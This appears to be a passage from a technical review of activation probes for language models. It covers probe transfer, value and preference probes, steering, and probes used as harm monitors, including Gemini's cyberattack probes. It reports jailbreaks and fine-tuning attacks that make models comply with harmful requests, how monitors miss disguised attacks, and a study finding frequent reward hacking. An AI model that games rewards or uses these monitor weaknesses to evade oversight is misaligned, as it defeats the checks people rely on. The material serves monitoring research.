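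The remaining signal can still be useful. When allowed to flag 20 percent of cases, a probe trained on Wikipedia text caught about one in eight of the question-answering errors that a confidence check missed. But a user who already has the model's output probabilities gains much less from the probe than its raw correlation suggests. For a value probe, the corresponding controls could be the text's sentiment, its length, and the rating the model gives when asked.

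### Why the weights do not fit another model

A probe's weights refer to positions in one model's activation vector, and another model might store the same information in different positions. In the first worked example, the weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and an intercept of −0.6 gave the activation (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 0.5. If a second model stores the same three numbers in reverse order, as (0.5, −1, 2), and its later layers are adjusted for the new order, it behaves identically to the first model, but the old probe returns −1.3.

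Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, treat this more generally. Two models can carry out the same computation with different internal coordinates, and at the final layer the difference takes the form h′ = Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c a fixed vector. The new probe then needs the weights and intercept

w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and b′ = b − w′·c

to give the same scores as before. In practice nobody knows A, and for two separately trained models no exact A need exist. One can estimate it by running both models on the same texts, but with 4,096 dimensions it has nearly 17 million entries.

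A probe also cannot be applied directly to a model whose activation vectors have a different length. Apollo Research's probe for the 70-billion-parameter model has more weights than the smaller models' activation vectors have entries. In the August 2026 re-examination, using only part of the probe's coordinates gave average AUROC values between 0.45 and 0.49, no better than guessing. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) look for a safety direction that several image generators could share. They observe that existing safety methods mostly need retraining for each new model.

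The usual solution is to keep the training texts and fit a new probe. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained classifiers for harmful content only on Llama-3.1-8B and lists transfer to other models as untested. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports that Khatri and Chan (2026) have since reproduced safety probes across model families.

A probe trained on a different model may work much better or worse, even with the same texts and method. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* measured the error of truth probes trained on a million labels. The error was 0.044 for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. The trend for ordinary Qwen3.5 models predicts an error of 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion.

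Probe results can differ even between models of similar size. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and activations of the same length, but Carmichael found a signal beyond output confidence in Mistral and almost none in Llama. A rebuilt probe may therefore fail because the new model does not hold the information in a form that a linear probe can read.

### After fine-tuning

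Fine-tuning starts from the weights of an existing model, so the activations keep the same number of dimensions and much of their structure. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that fine-tuning reuses functions that individual neurons acquired in pretraining. A probe trained on the original model therefore has a better chance of working on a fine-tuned version than on an unrelated model, where it has no reasonable chance.

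When a probe fails on another model, the information it read may have moved or disappeared. Leask and Al Moubayed found that a simple transformation of the activations partly explains some failures of probes moved from a base model to its fine-tuned version. They express a probe direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations. If fine-tuning has rotated the activations, for example, one can recover the rotated direction without new labels by running the same texts through the fine-tuned model and summing the new activations with the old weights.

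A probe cannot work on a fine-tuned model if fine-tuning has removed the distinction it reads. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compared how clearly harmful and harmless content separate in 14 model configurations from four families. Some changes to safety training collapsed or rotated this separation, and others left it intact. The study's tool, which uses the separation to detect such changes, classified 10 of the 14 configurations correctly, so the separation is informative but far from dependable for this purpose. By contrast, the harmfulness detector from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* still worked after the one fine-tuning attack its developers tried.

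Running a small labelled test set through the fine-tuned model can narrow down the cause. If the old probe still ranks the texts well, as in Shire and Kim's tests of updated models, only the threshold needs adjusting. If it ranks them poorly but a newly trained probe does well, the direction has moved. If the new probe also fails, and earlier probes succeeded with the same number of examples, the distinction has probably become much harder to read at that layer, and the next step is to try other layers.

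## Whether a high reading means the model holds the value

A fairness probe may work on new texts and give similar readings when rebuilt, yet still reveal little about what the model values. Getting from "the activations score high for fairness" to "the model values fairness" requires several intermediate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four claims about one story

Suppose a user asks a model for advice about a bonus. Anna and Ben did equal work on a project, but their manager wants to give Ben the whole bonus because the two men play golf together. A fairness probe trained against neutral text returns a high reading, which might support any of four claims:

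1. The text concerns fairness. This requires only that the probe separates such stories from other texts, including ones with similar vocabulary. The manager's plan is unfair, so the high reading can't mean approval of fairness.
2. The model represents fairness. Some reading should change if Ben did all the work, and stay the same if only the wording changes. The harm probes that responded to phrasing failed a test of this kind.
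3. The model favours fairness. It should choose the equal split over the manager's plan, and make similar choices in many other stories, whichever option comes first.
4. Fairness shapes what the model does. It should recommend the equal split because the plan is unfair, and not because it tends to side against managers. Testing this takes an intervention on the activations.

A model playing a cynical consultant could satisfy the first two claims and still recommend the manager's plan.

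Fair decisions alone don't establish the fourth claim either. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) studies hiring and builds on audits that compare résumés differing in demographic details. A model that ignores those details passes such an audit, whether or not it represents fairness. Removing a demographic direction from the activations can also make decisions fairer, but this tests whether gender or race influences the decisions, not whether a fairness concept does.

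The model may also represent more than one kind of fairness. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) looks for separate sets of neurons for formal equality, which treats groups alike, and difference awareness, which recognises when groups differ in relevant ways. If Anna had worked shorter days because of a disability, the two principles could lead to different splits. The paper subtracts the summed activations of one set from those of the other to estimate which principle a model favours. The result is only a proxy, since neurons for a principle could also be active when the model processes that principle but answers against it.

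### A probe for what the model prefers

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) came closer to the third claim by training probes on models' choices instead of the topics of texts. They collected 6,000 tasks, including everyday requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and had each model choose which one to complete.

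From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number that summarises how strongly the model prefers it. Their method, a Thurstonian model, assumes that a task's appeal varies between occasions around its utility μ, with variance σ². The chance of choosing task A over task B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks A 84 percent of the time. The fit finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks, so that a habit of picking the first option would not favour any particular task.

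The researchers trained a ridge regression probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict utility from an activation at the end of the prompt. They used another 1,000 tasks to set the penalty and the last 1,000 for testing. The predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they left one topic at a time out of training and tested on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

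A probe could make its predictions by recognising the kind of task, since models tend to avoid harmful requests and accept harmless ones. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that represents a text's content. Probes trained on the models' own activations predicted better, especially on unfamiliar topics. This comparison doesn't fully rule out that those probes rely on task content, because a larger model may represent that content better than the encoder does.

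A better test keeps the task fixed and changes the preference. When the model was given instructions such as "you adore cheese", the changes in probe scores on the affected tasks correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in its choices. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to add or remove an interest. In 36 of 40 comparisons with Gemma, the task matching that interest showed the largest difference in probe score among 50 tasks.

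The researchers also steered Gemma's choices by adding the probe direction to the tokens of one task at layer 23 and subtracting it from those of the other. When the added vector was 6 percent as long as the average activation, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99 percent of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1 percent, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers settled on the 6 percent limit after seeing the results, but an effect this large hardly depends on that choice.

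At a push of 5 percent, steering changed Qwen's choices by 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, even though Qwen's probe predicted utilities better. The Qwen trial covered only ten pairs of tasks, so it could have missed a modest effect, but probably not one as large as Gemma's. The third claim therefore has good support for task preferences in both models, but the evidence for a causal role comes from Gemma.

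### When the reading follows the persona

Both models had been playing their default persona, the helpful assistant. Gilg and colleagues next gave them a prompt describing a character who enjoys cruelty. The researchers took 500 harmful tasks, each with a harmless rewrite, supplied a response that fulfilled each request, and read the probe at the end of the response. In Gemma, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones on average with the default persona, but 1.15 higher with the evil persona. The text-encoder probe still scored harmful tasks lower with the evil persona, although the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01.

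The sign changed cleanly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the supplied response. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed but didn't reverse. The result shows that a preference reading can change sign with the persona, but not that it always does.

Suppose the same thing happened with the bonus story. The model might favour the equal split as an assistant and the manager's plan as a ruthless executive, with the preference reading changing to match. Whether the model values fairness would then depend on the persona. A user's prompt can replace the default persona, which makes it hard to treat that persona's values as the model's own. Gilg and colleagues also found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences that persists across personas.

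The probes did detect something that personas share. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, so the predictions of a probe that only reproduced the assistant's preferences should have correlated negatively with them. Instead, the assistant's probe, applied to the evil persona's activations, predicted that persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24. This is better than the baseline but still weak, explaining only about 6 percent of the variation.

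A probe also carries over preferences from the persona it was trained on. Across 30 pairs of non-default personas, the probe's predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and at 0.43 with the active persona's. A reading can therefore mix the active persona's preferences with those of a persona the model isn't playing.

The evidence on fine-tuned personas is mixed. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, the assistant's probe was practically useless for predicting its utilities (correlation −0.10). In Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's probe beat the baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters, but the researchers used the best layer for each character, which inflates the results.

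The persona can also shift without an explicit instruction. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Representations of generic information mostly did not change in this way. The paper attributes the changes to the conversation cueing the model to play a role. A fairness reading from an isolated prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the same model fifty messages into a conversation.

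### Values with and without an instruction

Researchers can also mistake instruction-following for a value. If they tell a model to prioritise fairness and then derive a direction from its activations, that direction may partly represent following the instruction. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions obtained for Schwartz's ten values with and without such instructions.

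The researchers began with 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with language models. For the "intrinsic" direction, the model answered without a system prompt, the hidden instruction that normally precedes a conversation. For the "prompted" direction, it answered after a system prompt stating, for example, that it values stimulation. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers in each condition by whether they expressed the value. The researchers then averaged the activations over each answer's tokens and took the difference between the two groups' means.

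The two groups contain answers to different questions, so topic could account for part of each direction. The label "intrinsic" means only that no system prompt named the value. The model was still playing its default persona, so the label doesn't show that the value belongs to the model apart from any persona.

For the same value, the intrinsic and prompted directions had a positive cosine similarity. To study what they share, Han and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find the axis that best fits both vectors. For two vectors of equal length with a positive cosine, this axis is the direction of their sum. Such an axis exists even for unrelated vectors, so finding one does not by itself show that the two directions share anything meaningful. But the ten shared axes roughly reproduced the four broad groups in Schwartz's circle and the axes of difference did not, which is better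 evidence that the shared part concerns values.

To test what remains without the overlap, the researchers subtracted from each vector its projection onto the other. For example, if the intrinsic vector is (2, 1) and the prompted one is (3, 0), the intrinsic remainder is (0, 1). They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along each vector and measured the change in its answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, averaged over ten values and five languages.

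| Direction used for steering | Change with fixed answer options (6-point scale) | Change with free answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

When the model chose from fixed options, the prompted remainder kept most of its effect, while the intrinsic remainder lost most of its effect. When the model answered freely, the two were about equally effective. The prompted remainder's apparent strength may therefore have more to do with choosing an answer in a required format than with values.

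Steering along the intrinsic remainder also gave more varied answers than steering along the prompted one. With the intrinsic remainder, 40 percent of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20 percent for the prompted one. For the full vectors, the figures were much closer, at 36 and 34 percent. Steering along the prompted remainder tended to produce the obvious words, such as "achieve" and "excellence" for achievement.

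The researchers subtracted each value's intrinsic vector from its prompted vector and found that the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. Steering models along the average difference made them more obedient to a system prompt that encouraged them to comply with harmful requests. On one set of such requests, the success rate rose from 13 to 97 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 27 to 89 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

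A fairness probe trained only on instructed answers could therefore give a high reading partly because the model is following instructions. In the bonus story, the probe might score an instructed defence of the manager's plan higher than an unprompted objection to it. Including training examples without instructions would reduce this risk, but it wouldn't remove the influence of the default persona.

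### Recognising harm and refusing

A model can also represent a problem without acting on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse. In chat models, a few fixed tokens follow the user's message and mark where the reply begins. Removing these tokens lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 96 to 59 percent in Llama 3 and by 15 to 17 percentage points in two other models, which suggests that the decision to refuse forms largely at those tokens.

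The researchers then examined cases where the models had accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the last token of the user's message, the activations for accepted harmful requests mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, they mostly resembled those for accepted requests. The activations for refused harmless requests mostly resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position and those for refused requests at the second. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

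Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make Llama 3 refuse nearly all harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal mostly left it at "No".

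This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence about how the model assesses harm under refusal steering, because "No" also resembles a refusal. The steering could produce that word regardless of the assessment.

The fine-tuning attack, which used 50 to 400 examples of compliance, made the models accept harmful requests but hardly changed the harmfulness detector's readings. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, had a similar effect. But persuasive prompts sometimes lowered the readings as well as making the models comply.

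A fairness reading could fail to predict behaviour in the same way. The model might represent the manager's plan as unfair and still write a polite email announcing it, because the user asked for one. A probe that detects the unfairness would be correct about the second claim, but its reading would be poor evidence for the fourth.

### Detecting, steering and removing

A developer might want to detect when fairness is at issue, make the model give it more weight, or see how the model behaves without it. One direction may not work for all three purposes. Pahde and colleagues found that filters that detected a timestamp well did little to remove its influence.

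*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares a whole family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ is the covariance within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the balance. A very large λ gives the difference of means, and a small one brings in the tilt that helps classification. To compare steering fairly, the researchers adjusted each push so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. Steering favoured directions closer to the difference of means than the best probe direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, covering truthfulness and sentiment.

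The angle between the direction that detects a concept and the direction that controls it varies by concept. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an angle near zero for answer format but about 83 degrees for hallucination. A close match for one concept is therefore weak evidence of a close match for fairness.

*Decodability is Not Causality* compares the features that one truth probe for Gemma-2-9B relies on with those that affect the model's answers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Only about 12 percent of the features the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's "True" or "False" answer was most sensitive. Removing features that belonged to both groups flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features found only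 in the probe's group flipped about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped about 1 percent. The features found only in the probe's group therefore had some influence, but much less than their weights would suggest.

Removal is often treated as the decisive test. For a probe direction w of length one, it replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

so that the old probe can no longer read anything. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from Gemma, 98 to 99 percent of its choices stayed the same, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, between 4 and 25 percent. This is puzzling, and suggests that some choices are sensitive to disturbances that have nothing to do with preferences.

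*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why Gemma may still use its preference representation. Suppose a model stores the unfairness of the manager's plan, u, twice, as h = (u, u), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, u). The advice stays the same if later layers read the second copy, but may change if they read the first. A new probe can recover u from the second copy in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the model needs the information.

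In Jiang's experiments with small models on tasks such as tracking nested brackets, newly fitted probes recovered their accuracy after he removed a direction, in every case he checked. He then removed one direction after another until a linear probe could do no better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their original accuracy as a result, but less than 3 percent when he removed the same number of random directions. These tasks have exact answers, and a value may be spread over activations in ways that linear removal misses.

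Gilg and colleagues' results fit Jiang's explanation. After they removed the preference direction, a new probe predicted utilities on familiar topics almost as well as before, but its predictions on unfamiliar topics collapsed. Gemma's unchanged choices therefore show that it doesn't depend on that one direction, but it may still depend on preference information stored elsewhere.

Removing a direction can reduce the bias measured inside a model while making its outputs more biased. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) removed a gender direction from models that make recommendations. The internal measure of bias fell, but the recommendations for female and male users became more different. Someone who checked only the activations would have concluded that the models had become fairer.

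### What steering proves

If steering along a fairness direction changes the advice from keeping the manager's plan to splitting the bonus, later layers evidently respond to that change in the activations. Zhang and colleagues provided evidence of this kind when they altered a restaurant choice by steering towards equality. But successful steering doesn't show that the same direction produced the advice the model gave without steering.

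*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives an example of stronger evidence. The researchers fine-tuned a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the activation of one written state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model wrote the next state that follows from the edited one in 80 and 91 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent after random edits. When they changed the upcoming move, the next state changed accordingly. Simply pushing the model towards one answer could not produce this pattern, so the model was evidently computing with the edited state.

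Ordinary steering vectors did much worse in the same study. The researchers steered one model to convert verbs to the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between a model's activations when it was doing the task naturally and when it wasn't. Scaled down to that length, they produced less than 2 percent of the reference effect. Steering had changed the answers without recreating the state in which the model normally produces them.

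*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a real prompt produces. This alone is a mild warning, because even a tiny push could produce an activation that matches no natural one but is very close to one. The sizes that Shih and colleagues measured are more worrying.

Fairness has no such exact rule, but one could still test the edit in different situations. If the edit makes the model treat something as unfair, the model should suggest a different split in the bonus story and a different remedy when somebody jumps a queue. If the edit only adds the word "fair" to both answers, the direction probably just makes fairness-related words more likely.

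Failed steering is also ambiguous. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that the immediate effect of a small push on the probability of a concept's words is a product of three factors:

effect ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the push changes the model's output scores overall. Alignment is how well those changes favour the concept's words over others. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability the model already gives the concept's words. It falls from 0.5 at P = 0.5 to 0.03 at P = 0.001, so the same push has far less effect when the model is very unlikely to use those words.

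Across four model families and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of pushing along a concept's direction by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. Poor alignment could reverse the effect, making the concept's words less likely. All three factors depend on the context, so a direction that works in the bonus story may fail in a story about school admissions. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a model generally uses a concept.

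### Prediction without a causal role

A non-causal probe can still be useful. A barometer predicts rain because air pressure affects both its needle and the weather, even though moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Similarly, a fairness reading could predict a model's advice because both depend on the same earlier computation.

Qwen-3.5-122B is the clearest case of prediction without control. Steering hardly affected its choices at the layer where its preference probe predicted utilities with a correlation of 0.95. Someone could still use the reading to predict which tasks the model will choose. Shafran and Geva found little conflict between prediction and control when they restricted probes to directions with high capacity. The typical steering effect rose by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by 3 percent.

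The detector in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* is useful because it can flag a request as harmful even when the model complies. On persuasive jailbreaks that had fooled Qwen2, it caught 75 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 18 percent for Llama Guard 3. On jailbreaks that used a fixed template, it caught 54 percent and Llama Guard 3 caught 91 percent, so its advantage depends on the attack.

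If a probe's reading predicts behaviour but plays no part in causing it, the relation between them can break when circumstances change. For example, the assistant's preference probe stopped working on the fine-tuned sadist. A causal role doesn't guarantee a stable relation either. Gemma's preference direction controls choices, but its readings still depend on the persona.

How much it matters whether the model holds the value depends on the claim being made. For finding emails about unfair bonuses, a correlation that holds for those emails is enough. Predicting the model's advice requires a reading that tracks its choices under the personas it will adopt. Evidence that the representation plays a causal part is needed only to claim that the model gave its advice because the plan was unfair.

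## What to check before a reading is used for a decision

A company could use the same fairness probe to choose which emails a person reads first, to block emails automatically, or to support a claim that its model treats people fairly. Ranking emails for review only requires that problem emails tend to score higher than others. Blocking them also requires a threshold with few enough false alarms, and verdicts that would stay the same if someone rebuilt the probe. Claiming that the model treats people fairly requires evidence about what the model does, including in situations nobody has tested.

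### Ranking cases for review

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) measured how much a probe helps when people can check only some of a model's answers. Three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered questions about companies' financial filings, and a linear probe used each answer's average activation to estimate whether the answer was correct. On the larger of two question sets, Qwen3-8B got about 30 percent of the answers wrong. Reviewers who checked the 20 percent of its answers that the probe rated most likely to be wrong would find 45 percent of all errors, compared with 37 percent if they used the model's own rating of its answers and 20 percent if they picked answers at random. About two in three of the answers they checked using the probe would be wrong.

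The advantage depends on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe and a classifier that used only confidence signals from the model's output each found 38 percent of the errors. The probe's AUROC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang trained it on one set of financial questions and tested it on the other, so even this modest use requires labelled examples from the task the probe will be used on.

As a control, Wang's study used a linear probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. It still reached an AUROC of 0.625, because even a random network preserves surface features of the text. Against that baseline, the AUROC of 0.79 for the probe on the trained model seems less impressive than it does against chance (0.5).

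When readings are used to rank cases for review, the share of problems found within the actual review budget is a better measure than AUROC, which also counts performance at budgets the company will never have.

### Why most flags can be false

Automatic blocking is riskier, especially when what should be blocked is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a probe flags 90 percent of the harmful ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

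In general, the share of flags that are correct is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of true cases, c is the share of them that the probe catches, and f is the false alarm rate. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Flagged | Truly harmful | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,089 | 90 | 8% |
| The probe catches every harmful conversation | 1,099 | 100 | 9% |
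| The false alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 190 | 90 | 47% |
| 1,000 conversations are harmful | 1,890 | 900 | 48% |

Lowering the false alarm rate would help far more than raising the catch rate, since even a perfect catch rate would make little difference. If people review the flags, they have 1,089 conversations to check instead of 100,000, so the flags are useful even though most are wrong. If the system blocks every flagged conversation, it blocks 999 harmless ones.

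The problem disappears when true cases are common. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports on probes for reward hacking, which means meeting a task's measure of success without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of the attempts that three open models made at common test tasks. If half of all attempts are true cases, a probe with the catch rate and false alarm rate from the example is right about 99 percent of the time when it flags an attempt.

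Very low false alarm rates are hard to establish. If a probe flags none of 1,000 harmless test texts, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That would mean about 300 false alarms in the example, more than three times the number of correct flags. The harmless test texts must also resemble the texts the probe will be used on, including harmless ones that sound alarming.

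### An error band around the threshold

A system that blocks texts should also avoid decisions that another run or a rebuilt probe would reverse. One way is to have a person review every text whose reading falls within a band around the threshold.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that a text's score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across serving configurations and 0.15 across probes that people rebuild from new examples. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up, so the total standard deviation is

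√(0.02² + 0.15²) = √0.0229 ≈ 0.15

If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of them are smaller than two standard deviations, so the band extends about 0.30 on either side of the threshold. A reading 0.21 above the threshold falls inside the band and goes to review, while one 0.40 above it gets an automatic yes.

The reading of 0.21 is 1.4 standard deviations above the threshold. If nothing else is known about the text, there is about an 8 percent chance that the average score over many rebuilt probes would fall below the threshold. The chance that the next rebuilt probe would score the text below the threshold is higher, about 16 percent, because that probe would have its own error.

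The formula also shows that the rebuilding error is the one worth reducing. Removing all the numerical error would lower the total only from 0.151 to 0.150. Averaging the scores of nine independently rebuilt probes would cut the rebuilding error from 0.15 to 0.05 and the total to about 0.054. The band would then extend about 0.11 on either side, and the reading of 0.21 would no longer need review. Averaging works only if each probe has its own training examples.

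A team can estimate the two standard deviations by scoring the same few hundred texts, including plenty near the threshold, in several serving configurations and with several rebuilt probes. The team standardises the probes' scores before comparing them. If the two errors tend to go in the same direction, the total is larger than the formula gives.

The band doesn't account for bias, such as a security probe's tendency to score machine-written text too low. Rebuilt probes that share the bias give similar readings, so a reading far outside the band can still be wrong.

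### How Google tests and combines its Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* is the most detailed public account of probes built for everyday use. Its findings shaped the probes Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. The researchers trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

Each probe was tested on nine collections of prompts that differ in kind from the training data. Four collections are harmless and include ordinary coding requests, prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens, and security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known data breach worked. The other five contain attacks, including requests hidden in long code, conversations that turn malicious over several messages, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories.

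To set the threshold, the researchers minimised a weighted average of the error rates on separate validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. Readers can see these weights and disagree with them, which they can't do with a default threshold of 0.5.

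| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short requests | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Probe selected by the researchers | 0.7% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, because one harmful request hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe is a small neural network that computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Anyone who relies on such a probe should look at each error rate separately, because this one missed 42 percent of the disguised attacks even though its weighted error was only 2.64 percent.

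Even a false alarm rate of 0.7 percent is too high for automatic blocking if attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 short requests are attacks. The selected probe missed 8.6 percent of ordinary short attacks, so it would catch about 91 of the 100. It would also flag about 700 harmless requests, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

The researchers therefore combined the probe with a larger classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a cascade with two thresholds. Requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold count as harmless, those it scores above the upper one count as attacks, and Flash classifies the rest. Sending Flash about 8 percent of the requests gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request also had a lower error than Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap,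 so the savings are better established than the gains in accuracy.

The researchers chose the range between the two thresholds for its effect on cost and errors, whereas the error band depends on how much a reading varies. A probe can give stable readings in a range where it is often wrong, so a user needs to check both the range and the error band.

The researchers also trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This lowered the weighted test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical seed, while the best design beat the linear probe by 3.9 points. All 100 versions of a probe used the same training examples, so the spread between them does not show how much results would vary with different training data.

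### Does the probe beat the model's own behaviour?

A probe adds little protection if it flags only requests the model would refuse anyway. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) tested this with 15 open models and 38 ways of scoring harm from activations.

The main test set contains 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, reworded so that each looks like the other kind. For example, some harmful requests come with a respectable justification, and some harmless ones contain violent words. The typical model refused 32 percent of the harmful requests and 4.5 percent of the harmless ones.

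A monitor can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall, so the researchers compared monitors at equal false alarm rates. If a model refused 24 of the harmless requests, they set the monitor's threshold to flag 24 as well. They then counted how many harmful requests each caught. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Method | What it reads | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
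| The model's own refusal | The reply | 32% |
| Latent Guard | Activation at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, 2,000 examples per class | Activation at the end of the request | 31% |
| Text-embedding classifier, same examples | Only the text | 33% |
| Latent Guard | Activation just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only the text | 40% |

Latent Guard, the harmfulness detector from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compares a request's activations with the average activations of harmful and harmless examples. Its developers meant it to be used at the last token of the request, but there it did worse than the refusal in 13 of the 15 models. At the last token before the reply, it did better in 12 models and clearly worse in none. The median gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points, which is less than the difference between the medians in the table.

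At the later position, however, the monitor mostly reads the model's own decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues showed this by comparing pairs of models on requests that one model refused and the other answered. For models A and B, they calculated

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

where π_A is the chance that A's monitor scores a request that A refused above one that A answered, and π_B is the same for B. Suppose both monitors gave every request the same score. If that score ranked A's refusals higher 70 percent of the time, it would rank B's refusals higher only 30 percent of the time, and Π would be zero. A positive value means that each monitor follows its own model's decisions.

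On a separate set of requests, the typical value for Latent Guard was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. On the reworded requests, all 38 activation-based methods that clearly beat the refusal had values of at least 0.25. Much of the gain also came from the researchers counting refusals by searching the replies for standard phrases. An audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method counted as answers found only 13 that gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals that were worded differently.

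The reading just before the reply has the best score, but it is likely to fall if a clever prompt persuades the model to answer. Someone who wants an independent check on the model should therefore be wary of it. The study did not test monitors that combine many token positions, and these might work better. Each model's threshold is based on only about 24 harmless requests, so the results for individual models are also uncertain.

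The choice of harmless test texts can reverse the result. When the researchers set the threshold using only harmless requests with alarming words, a linear probe applied at the end of the request beat the model's refusals by 47 percentage points. At that threshold, the probe also flagged 59 percent of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the typical model refused 4 percent of them. A user who saw only the first result might deploy a probe that blocks most harmless jailbreak-style requests.

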